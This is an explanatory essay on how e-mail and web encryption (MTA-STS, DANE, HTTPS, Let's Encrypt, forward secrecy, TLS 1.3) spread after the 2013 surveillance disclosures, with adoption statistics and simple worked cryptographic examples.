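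Few domains have adopted MTA-STS. URIports' *MTA-STS adoption* counted 7,377 of the top million domains with a policy in the first week of 2026, or 0.7 percent, up from 2,975 two years earlier. DANE is more common. The latest total, posted to a sys4 mailing list in August 2022, was about 3.58 million domains, or 18.7 percent of those with DNSSEC.

The difference depends partly on who has to act. *Unraveling the Complexities of MTA-STS Deployment and Management in Securing Email* (Ashiq, Fiebig and Chung, 2025) points out that one mail company can publish DANE records for its servers and cover all the DNSSEC-signed domains that use them. For MTA-STS, the owner of each domain must publish a policy. The Dutch domain registry's *Growth of DANE security for mail slows down* attributes DANE's earlier growth mainly to large mail companies enabling it in bulk. The concentration of mail among a few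 providers therefore helps MTA-STS less, on its own, than it helped STARTTLS. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* reports that in July 2026 Google and Microsoft received mail for 38.6 percent of the popular domains that accept it. The businesses that own most of those domains still have to publish MTA-STS policies themselves.

Under a mandatory policy, a mistake can also block legitimate mail, a risk that opportunistic encryption avoids. Ashiq and colleagues examined 68,030 domains with MTA-STS records in September 2024 and found errors in 29.6 percent of them. Only 640 domains had errors that would make a compliant sender refuse to deliver mail, but a domain owner will notice the loss of an important message more readily than the absence of an attack.

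The sender also has to cooperate. In tests of 2,394 sending domains between February 2023 and November 2024, Ashiq and colleagues found that 19.6 percent checked MTA-STS policies and 29.8 percent checked DANE records. Large providers carry far more mail than these domain counts suggest, and Google and Microsoft enforce MTA-STS when sending. Messages between large providers may therefore be well protected even though most domains have no policy.

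In 2026 it was still easy to make some providers fall back to plaintext. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *They Will See Johnny's Message*, set up a receiving server that accepted only post-quantum key agreement but still allowed unencrypted mail. Six of the eight providers they tested could not agree on a key with it, and four of those six then delivered the message in plaintext.

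## The move of websites to HTTPS

A few large providers could encrypt most of the e-mail passing between them by changing their own servers, but moving the web to HTTPS depended on far more owners. A page loads over HTTPS only if the site's server supports it, and in 2013 most sites had no certificate and little reason to buy one. *Celebrating Ten Years of Encrypting the Web with Let’s Encrypt* (Hoffman-Andrews, 2023) reports that Firefox loaded 27 percent of pages over HTTPS that year. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for public websites in Chrome from nearly 97 percent to more than 99 percent, depending on the operating system. The change took years longer than encrypting data-center links, and much of the pressure for it was unrelated to the NSA.

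### What the percentages count

Published figures for HTTPS use vary widely because they count different things. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both search Google for "cats". Google uses HTTPS, but the sites in its results do not. Alice opens each of the first nine results in a new tab, so her browser loads Google once and 10 percent of her page loads use HTTPS. Bob opens the same nine results in one window, pressing the Back button to return to Google before opening the next. His browser loads Google nine times, so 50 percent of his page loads use HTTPS. A tap on either person's line would have exposed the same nine pages.

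Felt and her colleagues, who worked at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, compared several measures of HTTPS use. The main one counts each page that finishes loading. A broader one also counts moves within a page, such as clicking a friend's name on Facebook, which changes the address without loading a new page. An hour on Facebook can produce many of these moves but only one page load. A third measure is how long a page is in front of the user. The researchers also tested whether websites supported HTTPS, and used public data on the traffic crossing a link in Japan.

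| What the figure counts, early 2017 | Share using HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Page loads, Chrome on Windows, United States | 63% |
| The same, with moves within a page added | 77% |
| Time spent on pages, Chrome on Windows, United States | 76% |
| Page loads, Chrome on Android, United States | 57% |
| Page loads, Chrome on Windows, Japan | 36% |
| Web traffic by volume on the Japanese link | About 40% |
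| A list of about a million active websites, HTTPS available | 40% |
| The same list, HTTPS by default | 10% |

The share of page loads that use HTTPS is much higher than the share of sites that do, because people spend most of their time on a few large sites, which adopted it first. Traffic volume is a poor measure of how much private reading a tap exposes, since one streamed film uses more data than thousands of pages of text.

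New America's *Case Study #1*, a short history of the move to HTTPS, reports that HTTPS grew from 13 percent of web traffic in 2014 to over half by the end of 2016, but it does not define "traffic." If the first figure measures volume and the second measures page loads, much of the apparent fourfold rise comes from the change in measure. Firefox's count of page loads is a better basis for comparing years because it runs from the time of the disclosures to the present.

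### Encryption before June 2013

Netscape created HTTPS in the mid-1990s so that people could safely send credit card numbers. According to *History of HTTPS Usage* (2018), an essay by a Google employee, most people associated it with shops and banks for years. Other sites began to use it for their login pages, then went back to plain HTTP once the user had signed in.

This left a serious gap because, after a login, the browser identifies the user by sending a cookie, a short piece of text, with each request. Anyone who copies the cookie can use the account without the password. In October 2010 a programmer released Firesheep, a browser extension that automatically copied the cookies of people on the same open Wi-Fi network. Someone in a coffee shop could take over a stranger's Facebook or Twitter account with a few clicks. Senator Chuck Schumer demonstrated the attack at his local coffee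 shop, according to New America.

Facebook offered HTTPS as an option three months later and said it hoped to make it the default. Twitter added an option in March 2011, and Google turned on HTTPS that October for searches by people signed in to their accounts. Gmail had turned it on in January 2010, a change New America attributes to Chinese hacking. So several of the largest sites had begun to encrypt ordinary use by the time Snowden copied his documents, and their main worries were thieves on Wi-Fi and attackers in China.

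The computing overhead of HTTPS was also falling. When Gmail added a setting in 2008 to always use HTTPS, Google left it off by default because encryption could make mail slower. Two years later, the Gmail team reported that encryption accounted for less than 1 percent of the processing load on its main servers and added less than 2 percent to network traffic.

Those savings were mostly on the server. Users still noticed a delay, because setting up an encrypted connection required extra messages back and forth. Naylor, Finamore and colleagues (2014), in *The Cost of the “S” in HTTPS*, loaded each of the 500 most popular websites 20 times with HTTP and 20 times with HTTPS. On a 3G mobile connection, HTTPS added more than half a second for about 90 percent of the sites. On fiber, it added that much for 40 percent of pages. HTTPS also prevents network operators from answering requests with stored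 copies, because their machines can't read the requests. One large European mobile carrier was serving 15.6 percent of its data this way.

### How much the disclosures added

Naylor and colleagues also provide the best data on web traffic before and after June 2013. They logged the connections of about 25,000 home broadband customers of a large European internet provider from April 2012 to September 2014. The HTTPS share of web connections more than doubled in two years, reaching 44.3 percent by the end of the study. But one of the sharpest jumps came in April 2013, two months before the first Snowden story, when Facebook turned on HTTPS for all its users.

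Facebook announced this default only in July 2013, but the traffic shows that the change had reached these customers earlier, and Facebook had stated the goal in January 2011. *History of HTTPS Usage* quotes the announcement as an example of companies scrambling to respond to the leaks, a natural reading if one knows only the date of the post.

Between the first week of April 2012 and the same week in 2014, the HTTPS share of uploaded data rose from 45.7 percent to about 80 percent. Roughly 23 percentage points of that increase came in the first year, before the disclosures. The HTTPS share of downloaded data grew by 4.2 points in the first year and 13.8 in the second, largely because YouTube began sending video over HTTPS in January 2014. (Felt and colleagues later mistakenly cited the 13.8-point increase as the HTTPS share of downloads.) YouTube's timing is consistent with both a response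 to the leaks and a plan Google had been following since 2010, and the traffic data are not enough to tell which explains the change.

Wikipedia is the clearest case of a direct response. In August 2013 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, wrote that it appeared to be "specifically targeted by XKeyscore", an NSA system for searching intercepted traffic. The foundation was already preparing its servers for HTTPS and promised to speed up the work. By the end of the month, HTTPS was the default for logged-in users. Yahoo Mail, which had first offered HTTPS, as an option, in late 2012, promised in October 2013 to make it the default and did so in January 2014.

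New America concluded that Chinese hacking and the Snowden revelations together "turbo-charged" HTTPS adoption, and that Snowden forced Google's competitors to follow it. This is too strong for Facebook but about right for Yahoo. The disclosures probably brought some large sites forward by months or a few years. This estimate is much less precise than that of James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, who said in 2016 that Snowden had sped up encryption by seven years.

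The leaks may have had a larger, though less measurable, effect on which pages technical people thought needed encryption. *History of HTTPS Usage* says that before the leaks, they thought news, blogs and reference pages could stay in plaintext. Afterward, many more of them wanted everything to use HTTPS eventually. This is one observer's impression, but it makes sense. Firesheep had given sites a reason to encrypt pages with a login, and an agency recording which articles people read was a reason to encrypt the rest as well. Most websites had no login, and they lacked Facebook's engineering resources for the move to HTTPS.

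### Free certificates for small sites

Even after computing costs had fallen, small sites faced two obstacles, one of them technical. Hosting companies put many sites on one machine with a single numerical address, and the machine has to present the right site's certificate before it can read the visitor's request. An extension called Server Name Indication, or SNI, solved this in 2003 by having the browser put the site's name in its first message, but old software did not support it. Android versions without SNI still accounted for 41 percent of Android devices in July 2013 and fell below 1 percent only in June 2017.

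The other obstacle was the certificate, which could cost as much as $1,999 a year, according to Naylor and colleagues. Even a cheap one meant filling in forms, installing files by hand and remembering to renew. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), made certificates free and automated these steps. *Let's Encrypt* (2020), a summary of a paper by the project's founders, traces its beginnings to 2012 and 2013, so the idea may predate the leaks. The founders announced the project in November 2014, issued the first certificate in September 2015 and opened the service to the public that December.

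Suppose Ana runs a bakery's website. A program on her server, such as EFF's Certbot, creates a pair of keys and asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate covering the bakery's domain name. Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, usually a random string that the program must publish at a particular address on the site. The program can instead put the answer in the domain's DNS records. If Let's Encrypt finds the right answer there, it concludes that the requester controls the domain and issues the certificate. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires, currently after 90 days.

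The certificate verifies control of the domain name but nothing about Ana or her bakery. An attacker who could redirect Let's Encrypt's check to another machine might therefore obtain a certificate for her site. To make this harder, Let's Encrypt checks from several places on the internet at once, and most of the checks must succeed. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) reported a plan to raise the number of checks from five to seven in November 2026.

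A new authority also has to persuade browser makers to trust it, which can take years. Let's Encrypt avoided the wait because IdenTrust, an established authority, vouched for its certificates. ISRG's *10 years* (2025) says the service could not have launched without IdenTrust's backing.

Automation saved Ana time, and it also let hosting companies obtain certificates for all their customers at once. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) describes support built into web server programs and large hosting platforms. In 2016, WordPress used Let's Encrypt to turn on HTTPS for every blog it hosted. Squarespace and Shopify, which host small businesses' sites and shops, contributed much of the growth that took Let's Encrypt to a million certificates a day in September 2018. Cloudflare, which delivers other companies' websites from its own servers, had encrypted all the sites it served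 in 2014, before Let's Encrypt opened. Many site owners therefore got HTTPS without asking for it, much as many domain owners got DANE from their mail companies.

By November 2026 Let's Encrypt was serving more than 750 million websites, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026). Let's Encrypt issues six to ten million certificates a day, according to its *How We Built a Data Warehouse Using ClickHouse* (2026). The daily number is a poor measure of growth, because every site needs several certificates a year.

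The same automation may soon help protect websites from weaknesses in widely used encryption. *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) reports that in December 2026 EFF was preparing Certbot to protect nearly 50 million domains after the disclosure of such weaknesses. Switching directly to post-quantum signatures would greatly increase the data needed to open each connection, so Let's Encrypt is working on certificates that share one signature across a batch.

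### Pressure from search engines and browsers

Free certificates removed a reason not to encrypt, and Google and the browser makers gave site owners, including small businesses such as bakeries, several reasons to do so. Google began ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results, using what it called "a very lightweight signal". Even a small advantage may have persuaded some site owners, because they care about their search rankings.

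Browsers also reserved new features for HTTPS pages, including access to a visitor's camera and microphone, and service workers, which let a site keep working when the connection drops. Large sites could hardly compete with phone apps without such features. Felt and colleagues attribute part of the growth in HTTPS among the top 100 sites outside Google to demand for them. In that group, the share of sites using HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 percent between February 2016 and February 2017.

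Browser warnings gave even small sites a reason to move to HTTPS. In January 2017 Chrome began to mark HTTP pages as "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and Firefox introduced a similar warning at about the same time. Chrome extended the label to every HTTP page in July 2018. After that, Chrome users who visited a bakery's HTTP site would see the label even if the site only listed opening hours.

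### Growth before and after Let's Encrypt

The share of Firefox page loads using HTTPS rose from 27 percent in 2013 to 39 percent at the start of 2016, or about five or six percentage points a year. Willison (2025) gives the date for the second figure. ISRG (2019) reported a share of more than 80 percent four years after Let's Encrypt issued its first certificates. By this rough comparison, growth after the launch averaged about ten points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate.

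Let's Encrypt was probably an important cause of the faster growth, but page loads alone can't show how important. Large sites account for most page loads, and they could already afford certificates. The browser warnings, the reserved features and the changes at hosting companies also mostly happened in the same four years. ISRG (2025) itself does not claim all the credit.

Counts of websites more directly measure what Let's Encrypt set out to change. On the list of about a million sites, the share with HTTPS available rose from 30 to 40 percent between April 2016 and February 2017, and the share using it by default doubled from 5 to 10 percent. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among smaller sites to hosting platforms such as Squarespace and to Let's Encrypt, which had more than 20 million active certificates by February 2017. Browser warnings had barely begun, so this period is better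 evidence for the effect of free certificates than the years that followed.

The web took far longer to encrypt than e-mail sent from Gmail, 80 percent of which was encrypted in transit less than two years after the first disclosures. Most desktop page loads used HTTPS by early 2017, more than three and a half years after the disclosures. In Firefox, the worldwide share of page loads using HTTPS passed 80 percent only in 2019, after more than six years.

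### The plateau

Thompson and colleagues put HTTPS's share of Chrome page loads at 30 to 45 percent in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent around 2020, with little growth since. Firefox's long-running count has stayed near 80 percent. The two browsers load much the same web, so most of the difference must come from how page loads are counted or who uses each browser.

Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, in *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (2025), found that Firefox's older measure of HTTPS use was too low because of how it treated errors, stored pages and redirects. They built a new measure and collected results from more than 140 million users between 7 January and 3 February 2025. It showed that 90.4 percent of page loads started as HTTPS, and that the browser or the site upgraded another 1.7 percent. The remaining 7.9 percent consisted of 5.5 percent that went to devices on local networks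 and 2.4 percent that went to other sites over plain HTTP.

The local devices are mostly home routers and the like, whose settings pages have addresses such as 192.168.0.1. Millions of routers share that address, so no one can prove sole control of it and no public authority can issue a certificate for it. Traffic between a laptop and a router in the same house doesn't pass through a cable landing or an exchange, so it is reasonable to leave it out when estimating what an agency at a hub can read. Without it, HTTPS accounts for about 97.5 percent of Firefox's page loads, close to Chrome's figures for public sites.

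| Chrome page loads over HTTPS, October 2025 | All sites | Public sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 84% | Nearly 97% |
| Windows | 95% | 98% |
| Android and Mac | – | Over 99% |

ISRG suspects that organizations' internal sites account for much of the remaining unencrypted traffic, and Chrome's figures support this. Many Linux users are developers and system administrators, who work with local machines all day. When a company has several offices, its internal traffic can cross a long-distance line, so excluding all internal traffic makes the result look slightly better than it should.

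HTTPS use also varies widely between countries. In the Firefox study, HTTPS covered 98.0 percent of page loads in Denmark, 55.2 percent in Myanmar and 51.2 percent in Sudan. The average for ten of the world's least developed countries was 72.2 percent. Kerschbaumer and colleagues think the overall rise flattened partly because more people in poorer countries came online. Google's *HTTPS encryption on the web* says that some governments and organizations block or degrade HTTPS, and that some older devices will never support modern encryption. A tap on a cable serving Sudan may therefore still capture a good deal of readable browsing, although some of the unencrypted loads there will be local and won't cross the cable.

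Low HTTPS adoption need not last. In February 2017, the typical Firefox user in Japan loaded only 37 percent of pages over HTTPS, and the researchers could not say why Japan and South Korea were so far behind. By early 2025, HTTPS covered 93.8 percent of page loads in Japan. The two measures differ slightly, but the increase is plainly large.

### Chrome's permission prompt

Much of the remaining HTTP traffic on public sites is invisible to users, because the browser requests an old HTTP address and the site immediately redirects it to HTTPS. The first request still travels in plaintext, so a passive tap can read the page's full address. An active attacker can also block the redirect and keep the visitor on HTTP, much as an attacker on a mail route can delete the offer of STARTTLS.

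A site can use a standard called HSTS to tell browsers to connect only over HTTPS on later visits. Browsers also come with a list of sites that require HTTPS from the first visit, but the list had only about 106,000 entries in early 2025. Protecting first visits to other sites requires a change in the browser.

Few people will set their browsers to refuse unencrypted connections. Firefox has a mode that refuses HTTP unless the user agrees, but only about two million users ever turned it on, and about a third of them turned it off again. Chrome had offered a similar setting since 2022. In October 2025 Google said it would turn the setting on in April 2026 for the more than one billion users who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection, and in October 2026 for everyone else.

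On 21 October 2026 DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, announced that Google had turned the setting on by default for all users, on schedule. Chrome now asks for permission before it opens a public site over HTTP. The earlier "not secure" label appeared only after the browser had sent the request, and never appeared for a quick redirect. Oberoi (2026), in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*, confirms that the default covers desktop and mobile, and that users can still switch it off.

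Most people will rarely see the prompt. Chrome does not ask again about an approved site unless the user stays away for at least two weeks, and it exempts local addresses. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, quotes early figures from Google in which nearly 95 percent of desktop users saw no warning in a given week. Google could not have introduced the prompt in 2015, when more than half of page loads would have triggered it. The prompt may affect site owners more than users. Before the rollout, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP page loads and found that many had never given attention to moving to HTTPS, though the move was not especially hard for them.

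### What a tap on the line still shows

HTTPS hides the page someone reads and anything they type into it. It usually does not hide which site they are visiting, because an extension called Server Name Indication (SNI) puts the site's name in the browser's first message, before encryption begins. SNI made HTTPS affordable for small sites by letting them share a server, but it also lets anyone tapping the connection record which sites people visit.

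The European study shows how easily site names can be collected. Its equipment read them from the opening messages of encrypted connections, without breaking any encryption, and sorted the traffic by service, including Google, Apple, Hotmail and Twitter. The name reveals little about someone reading Wikipedia, which covers almost every subject, but it may be the most sensitive part of a visit to the site of a cancer clinic or a small political party.

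Someone tapping the line can learn the site's name in other ways too. The browser normally looks up the site's numerical address through DNS, often in plaintext, and the address may belong to only one site. A watcher who has loaded every page of a small site can also compare their sizes with those of the encrypted pieces on the line and sometimes work out which page a visitor opened.

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the site name in the browser's first message to the site. The site's host publishes a public key in DNS. The browser uses this key to encrypt the real site name and leaves only a general name belonging to the host visible. The host decrypts the real name and sends back the right certificate. The DNS lookup must also be encrypted, or a network tap can read the name there.

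| What a tap sees | HTTP | HTTPS | HTTPS with ECH and encrypted DNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the page | Yes | No | No |
| Full address of the page | Yes | No | No |
| Name of the site | Yes | Yes | Only the host's general name |
| Server's numerical address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timing and amount of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chrome and Firefox have supported ECH since 2023, but a browser can use it only if the site's host also supports it. Cloudflare was the first large host to turn it on widely, and few others had followed by 2025. ECH was therefore far less common than HTTPS, and anyone tapping a network could still read the names of most sites people visited.

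The benefit of ECH also depends on the host. If the bakery's site has its own numerical address, hiding the name achieves little, because the watcher can look up whose address it is. If the site shares an address with thousands of others at Cloudflare, the watcher learns only that someone visited one of them. But Cloudflare decrypts the visits to deliver the pages, so it sees both the name and the content. ECH thus works best for sites behind a large hub, and a government that can compel the company running that hub may still obtain information it can no longer get by tapping the cable.

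## Forward secrecy and the protection of recorded traffic

The HTTPS percentages count traffic that an eavesdropper cannot read in transit, but they do not show whether a recorded copy could be decrypted later. Someone tapping a cable can store the encrypted data and wait until someone steals the server's key, a court orders the company to hand it over, or a mathematician finds a way to decrypt the data without it. NSA procedures from 2009, which the Guardian published in June 2013, let the agency keep encrypted communications as long as they were useful for codebreaking.

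Storage limits this strategy. The MUSCULAR tap could save only a tiny part of the traffic passing it, so an agency would have to choose whose encrypted data to keep. The content also has to stay valuable. A source's name may still matter in ten years, while a card number will have expired. The damage from one stolen key depends on how the two machines agreed on their session keys.

### One key for every recording

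In 2012 most TLS connections used RSA key transport. *Towards Forward Secure Internet Traffic*, by Alashwali, Szalachowski and Martin, describes how it works. The browser picks a random secret, encrypts it with the public key in the server's certificate and sends the result to the server, which decrypts it with the matching private key. Both machines then derive the session keys from the secret and two random values they have already exchanged in plaintext.

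As an example with small numbers, suppose the server's public key is the pair 55 and 27, and its private key is 3. On Monday, Ana's phone picks 23 as its secret. It raises 23 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 12. The server raises 12 to the 3rd power, divides by 55 and recovers the secret as the remainder, 23. On Tuesday, the phone picks 31 and sends 26, and the server recovers 31 in the same way.

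Someone copying the line has 12, 26 and the public key. To find the private key, that person must factor 55 into 5 and 11. Subtracting one from each and multiplying the results gives 40. The private key is 3, because 3 times 27 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. Factoring 55 is easy, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor the numbers in modern keys, which are hundreds of digits long.

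A thief who steals the 3 a year later doesn't have to factor anything. The same private key decrypts every visitor's recorded traffic from the whole time the server used that key. The watcher never had to interfere with a connection, so neither Ana nor the server's owner would have noticed anything at the time. Alashwali and colleagues list several ways private keys have leaked or could leak, including software bugs, poor random numbers, social engineering and faster computers that can factor older, shorter keys.

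### A new secret for each connection

In ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, a form of key agreement, both machines pick new secret numbers for each connection. In the earlier example, with 2 and 19 as the public numbers, Ana's phone picked 7, the server picked 11, and both arrived at 13. On the next connection, the phone picks 8 and sends 9, the server picks 16 and sends 5, and the same calculation gives both 4.

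| Connection | Sent over the line | Shared secret | What a thief needs to read the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, RSA key transport | 12 | 23 | The server's private key, 3 |
| Tuesday, RSA key transport | 26 | 31 | The same private key, 3 |
| Monday, Diffie-Hellman | 14 and 15 | 13 | Monday's 7 or 11 |
| Tuesday, Diffie-Hellman | 9 and 5 | 4 | Tuesday's 8 or 16 |

The server still has a long-term private key, but it uses the key only to sign its temporary number. Someone who steals that key can impersonate the server on future connections, but only by altering live traffic. The thief cannot use it to decrypt old recordings if both machines have erased their temporary numbers.

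Forward secrecy protects only copies made on the line, not mail still stored in Ana's account.

### The turn in June 2013

Before TLS 1.3, the browser sent the server a list of the encryption methods it supported, and the server chose one. *Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018) used these unencrypted opening messages to find out what servers chose. The data covered 319.3 billion TLS connections logged between February 2012 and March 2018 at universities and research networks, mostly in North America.

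In 2012 more than 60 percent of the connections lacked forward secrecy because the servers selected the weaker method, even though more than 80 percent of browsers and other client programs supported forward secrecy. Server owners did not need new certificates to switch, and the elliptic-curve version of Diffie-Hellman was generally faster for the server than RSA. Default settings were probably part of the reason. Apache and Nginx, two widely used web server programs, were among those that needed manual configuration, according to Springall, Durumeric and Halderman (2016), in *Measuring the Security Harm of TLS Crypto Shortcuts*.

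The share of connections with forward secrecy began to rise steeply right after the first Snowden reports in June 2013 and was above 90 percent by 2018. Kotzias and colleagues noticed what looked like a small shift before June, and they warn that the timing does not prove that the disclosures caused the change.

The case for a causal link is still fairly good. TLS had included a forward-secret option since 1999, and its overhead did not change suddenly in June 2013. But the leaks made it much more believable that an agency would store traffic in bulk and obtain the keys later.

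But server owners had other reasons to revise their settings that year. In March 2013 researchers published an attack on RC4, a cipher that 60 percent of the logged connections still used in August. Between August and November, new versions of Chrome, Safari and Internet Explorer added support for TLS 1.2, which offered better ciphers. An administrator rewriting a server's cipher list for either reason could easily have turned on forward secrecy at the same time. The study also counted connections rather than servers, so a few very popular sites could have produced much of the sharp rise. The disclosures are the best available explanation for when the rise began, but they probably don't account for all of it.

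### Heartbleed

Another cause appeared in April 2014, when researchers disclosed a bug called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, the software that many servers used for TLS. An attacker could send a server a malformed message and receive a piece of its memory in reply, sometimes including the private key. Springall and colleagues report that the bug may have exposed the keys of 24 to 55 percent of popular websites.

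Theft of a server's private key was a remote possibility until Heartbleed let strangers attempt it over the internet. If a site used RSA key transport, one stolen key could decrypt years of recorded traffic. Springall and colleagues credit both Heartbleed and the Snowden disclosures with the growth of forward secrecy. That growth began ten months before Heartbleed, so Heartbleed cannot have started it, but it may well have sustained it.

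Server owners fixed Heartbleed much faster than they adopted forward secrecy. Kotzias and colleagues cite scans in which the share of vulnerable servers fell below 2 percent within a month. The RC4 cipher took until early 2018 to almost disappear from their data, five years after the first attack on it. Heartbleed was easy to exploit and received heavy press coverage, and owners could fix it with an update. The first attack on RC4 looked impractical, and dropping the cipher risked shutting out visitors with old software.

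### Shortcuts that kept old secrets

By May 2016, 90.2 percent of the popular websites with trusted certificates used forward secrecy with modern browsers. However, Springall and colleagues connected to the million most popular sites over nine weeks and found that many servers kept the secrets needed to decrypt a connection for days or weeks to save time and computing power. Recorded connections to these servers therefore remained vulnerable for longer than the use of forward secrecy would suggest.

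The most serious problem involved session tickets, which let a returning visitor skip most of the work of setting up a connection. The server encrypts the session key with a secret ticket key and sends the result to the browser as a ticket. On the next visit, the browser sends the ticket back, and the server decrypts it and resumes using the old session key. The ticket travels outside the encrypted part of the connection, so a tap can record it. Anyone who later steals the ticket key can decrypt the ticket, recover the session key and read the recorded traffic, even if the original connection used Diffie-Hellman.

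Yahoo, Pinterest and Yandex each used the same ticket key on the first and last days of the study, 63 days apart. Google and Twitter never used the same key on more than one day. Some companies shared a ticket key among many sites. One key served 79 banks and credit unions for 59 days. Cloudflare's largest group contained 62,176 sites, but Cloudflare changed their shared key in less than a day.

Other servers stored recent visitors' session keys themselves, or reused their own Diffie-Hellman numbers. If the server in the small example picks 11 and keeps it for a month, anyone who steals that number can work out the shared secret for every connection recorded that month, even though each visitor's phone picked a new number.

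| Longest period in which a thief could open an earlier recording | Share of popular HTTPS sites |
|---|---|
| More than 24 hours | 38% |
| More than 7 days | 22% |
| More than 30 days | 10% |

These are minimum figures, because the measurements could show when a server stopped accepting an old ticket but not whether it had erased the secret. To exploit the shortcuts, an eavesdropper with a tap also needed someone to break into the server, or get a legal order for its secrets, before the owner replaced them. With RSA key transport, the same opportunity could last for years. A count of forward-secret connections in 2016 therefore overstated the protection, although it had improved since 2012.

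### Random numbers that a watcher can predict

Forward secrecy also fails if the secret numbers are predictable. On 5 September 2013 the Guardian, the New York Times and ProPublica reported on BULLRUN, the NSA's program for defeating encryption. Suspicion soon fell on Dual EC, a random number generator endorsed by NIST.

Dual EC keeps a secret internal number. For each random number it generates, it uses one public constant to calculate the output and another to calculate the next internal number. Whoever chose the constants could have chosen them so as to know a hidden relation between them. Anyone who knows that relation and sees one long enough output can try the roughly 65,000 possible values of the few bits Dual EC leaves out, find the next internal number and predict all later output.

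A watcher may be able to see such output in TLS, because the random values that open each connection travel in plaintext. If the server then uses the same generator to pick its secret number, the watcher can predict the 11 and raise Ana's 14 to the 11th power to get 13, even if the server has since erased the 11.

NIST advised against using Dual EC within days of the reports and removed it from its draft guidance in April 2014. Suspicion also spread to other standards NIST had been involved in, including the elliptic curves that most forward-secret connections relied on. The leaked documents did not show that the NSA had tampered with those curves, but use of an alternative, Curve25519, which Kotzias and colleagues describe as "seen as being independent of NSA influence", grew to 22.2 percent of connections by February 2018.

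### The standards engineers respond

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is the open, largely volunteer body that writes most of the internet's technical standards, including TLS. In May 2014, eleven months after the first disclosures, it published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*. In the document, "attack" is a technical term for behavior that thwarts the intentions of the people communicating, whatever the watcher's motive. This definition let the engineers avoid arguing over whether the NSA's purposes were good. Under RFC 7258, designers of new protocols should make mass surveillance harder or more expensive where they can, and be ready to justify their choices.

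RFC 7258 had its effect through the protocols that came after it, above all TLS 1.3, although the IETF cannot force companies to follow its standards. The IETF started work on TLS 1.3 in 2014 and published it in August 2018. This version removed the option of RSA key transport. It also encrypts the server's certificate, which earlier versions sent in plaintext.

Leaving the choice to servers had not ensured forward secrecy. In scans between August and October 2018, Alashwali and colleagues found that 5.37 percent of the most popular domains still chose a method without it when offered a modern browser's list. Nearly two-fifths of those domains chose a forward-secret method when offered nothing else, so their owners had probably just left the preferences in the wrong order. Alashwali and colleagues also describe how a company cooperating with a government could choose the weaker method only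 for certain users, who could not tell that the server supported a better one.

In September 2016 BITS, a technology group representing large US financial companies, asked the IETF's TLS working group not to remove RSA key transport from TLS 1.3. Banks copy traffic inside their own data centers and decrypt it with stored server keys to look for fraud, malware and faults. With forward secrecy, the stored keys can't decrypt the copies. The working group refused, and its members replied that banks could keep using TLS 1.2 internally or collect the data directly on the servers. The banks expected that TLS 1.2 would eventually stop being an option and that collecting data on the servers would be expensive.

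In 2017 the cryptographer Matthew Green co-wrote a compromise proposal in which a data center's servers would reuse a Diffie-Hellman private key and give a copy to the bank's monitoring equipment. Opponents answered that an agency tapping the public internet could use the same arrangement, and the working group did not adopt the proposal. In 2018 ETSI, a European standards body, published a variant for businesses based on a similar idea.

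The banks had a real need to read the traffic, and it was their own. But forward secrecy is meant to prevent anyone from decrypting a stored copy with a stored key, and a protocol that let a bank's monitoring equipment do this would let a spy's do it too. Keeping the old method for everyone would have left millions of public sites at risk for the sake of a few thousand private networks, which had other ways to monitor their traffic.

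Network operators also complained that TLS 1.3 left them less to inspect. Mobile carriers, schools and companies had used the visible parts of connections to block harmful sites, manage congestion and find faults. Some of their equipment also unintentionally delayed the new protocol. *The Era of TLS 1.3* (Holz, Amann and colleagues, 2019) reports that when Firefox and Chrome began testing TLS 1.3 in February 2017, some widely used filtering devices could not handle it, and the browser makers temporarily withdrew it. The protocol's designers got around this by having the browser's first message give its version as TLS 1.2 and list the real version in an extension.

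Once that was solved, TLS 1.3 spread much faster than TLS 1.2, which had taken about six years after publication to reach half of connections. Facebook reported that more than half of its internet traffic was already using TLS 1.3 in the month the IETF published it. Holz and colleagues attribute the early growth to a handful of companies. Facebook and Google control both popular apps or browsers and the servers behind them, and Cloudflare could turn the protocol on for its customers' sites. By the third quarter of 2026, TLS 1.3 and QUIC, a newer transport protocol that builds on it, accounted for 93.89 percent of web traffic to Cloudflare, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

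TLS 1.3 still lets a returning browser start a connection from a secret saved on an earlier visit, with or without a new Diffie-Hellman exchange. The browser can also send data in its first message, but only the saved secret protects that data, so it lacks full forward secrecy.

### Protecting recordings from future computers

Ephemeral Diffie-Hellman protects recorded traffic from a thief who steals the server's key, but not from someone who can calculate Ana's 7 from the 14 on the line. A large enough quantum computer could do this for numbers of any practical size. No such machine is publicly known to exist, but companies have started to replace the method because a watcher could collect traffic now and decrypt it when the machine arrives. The NSA has warned that this collecting has already begun. Unlike in 2013, when companies were responding to documents about what an agency was doing,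 they are now preparing for a kind of decryption that nobody has yet shown anyone can carry out.

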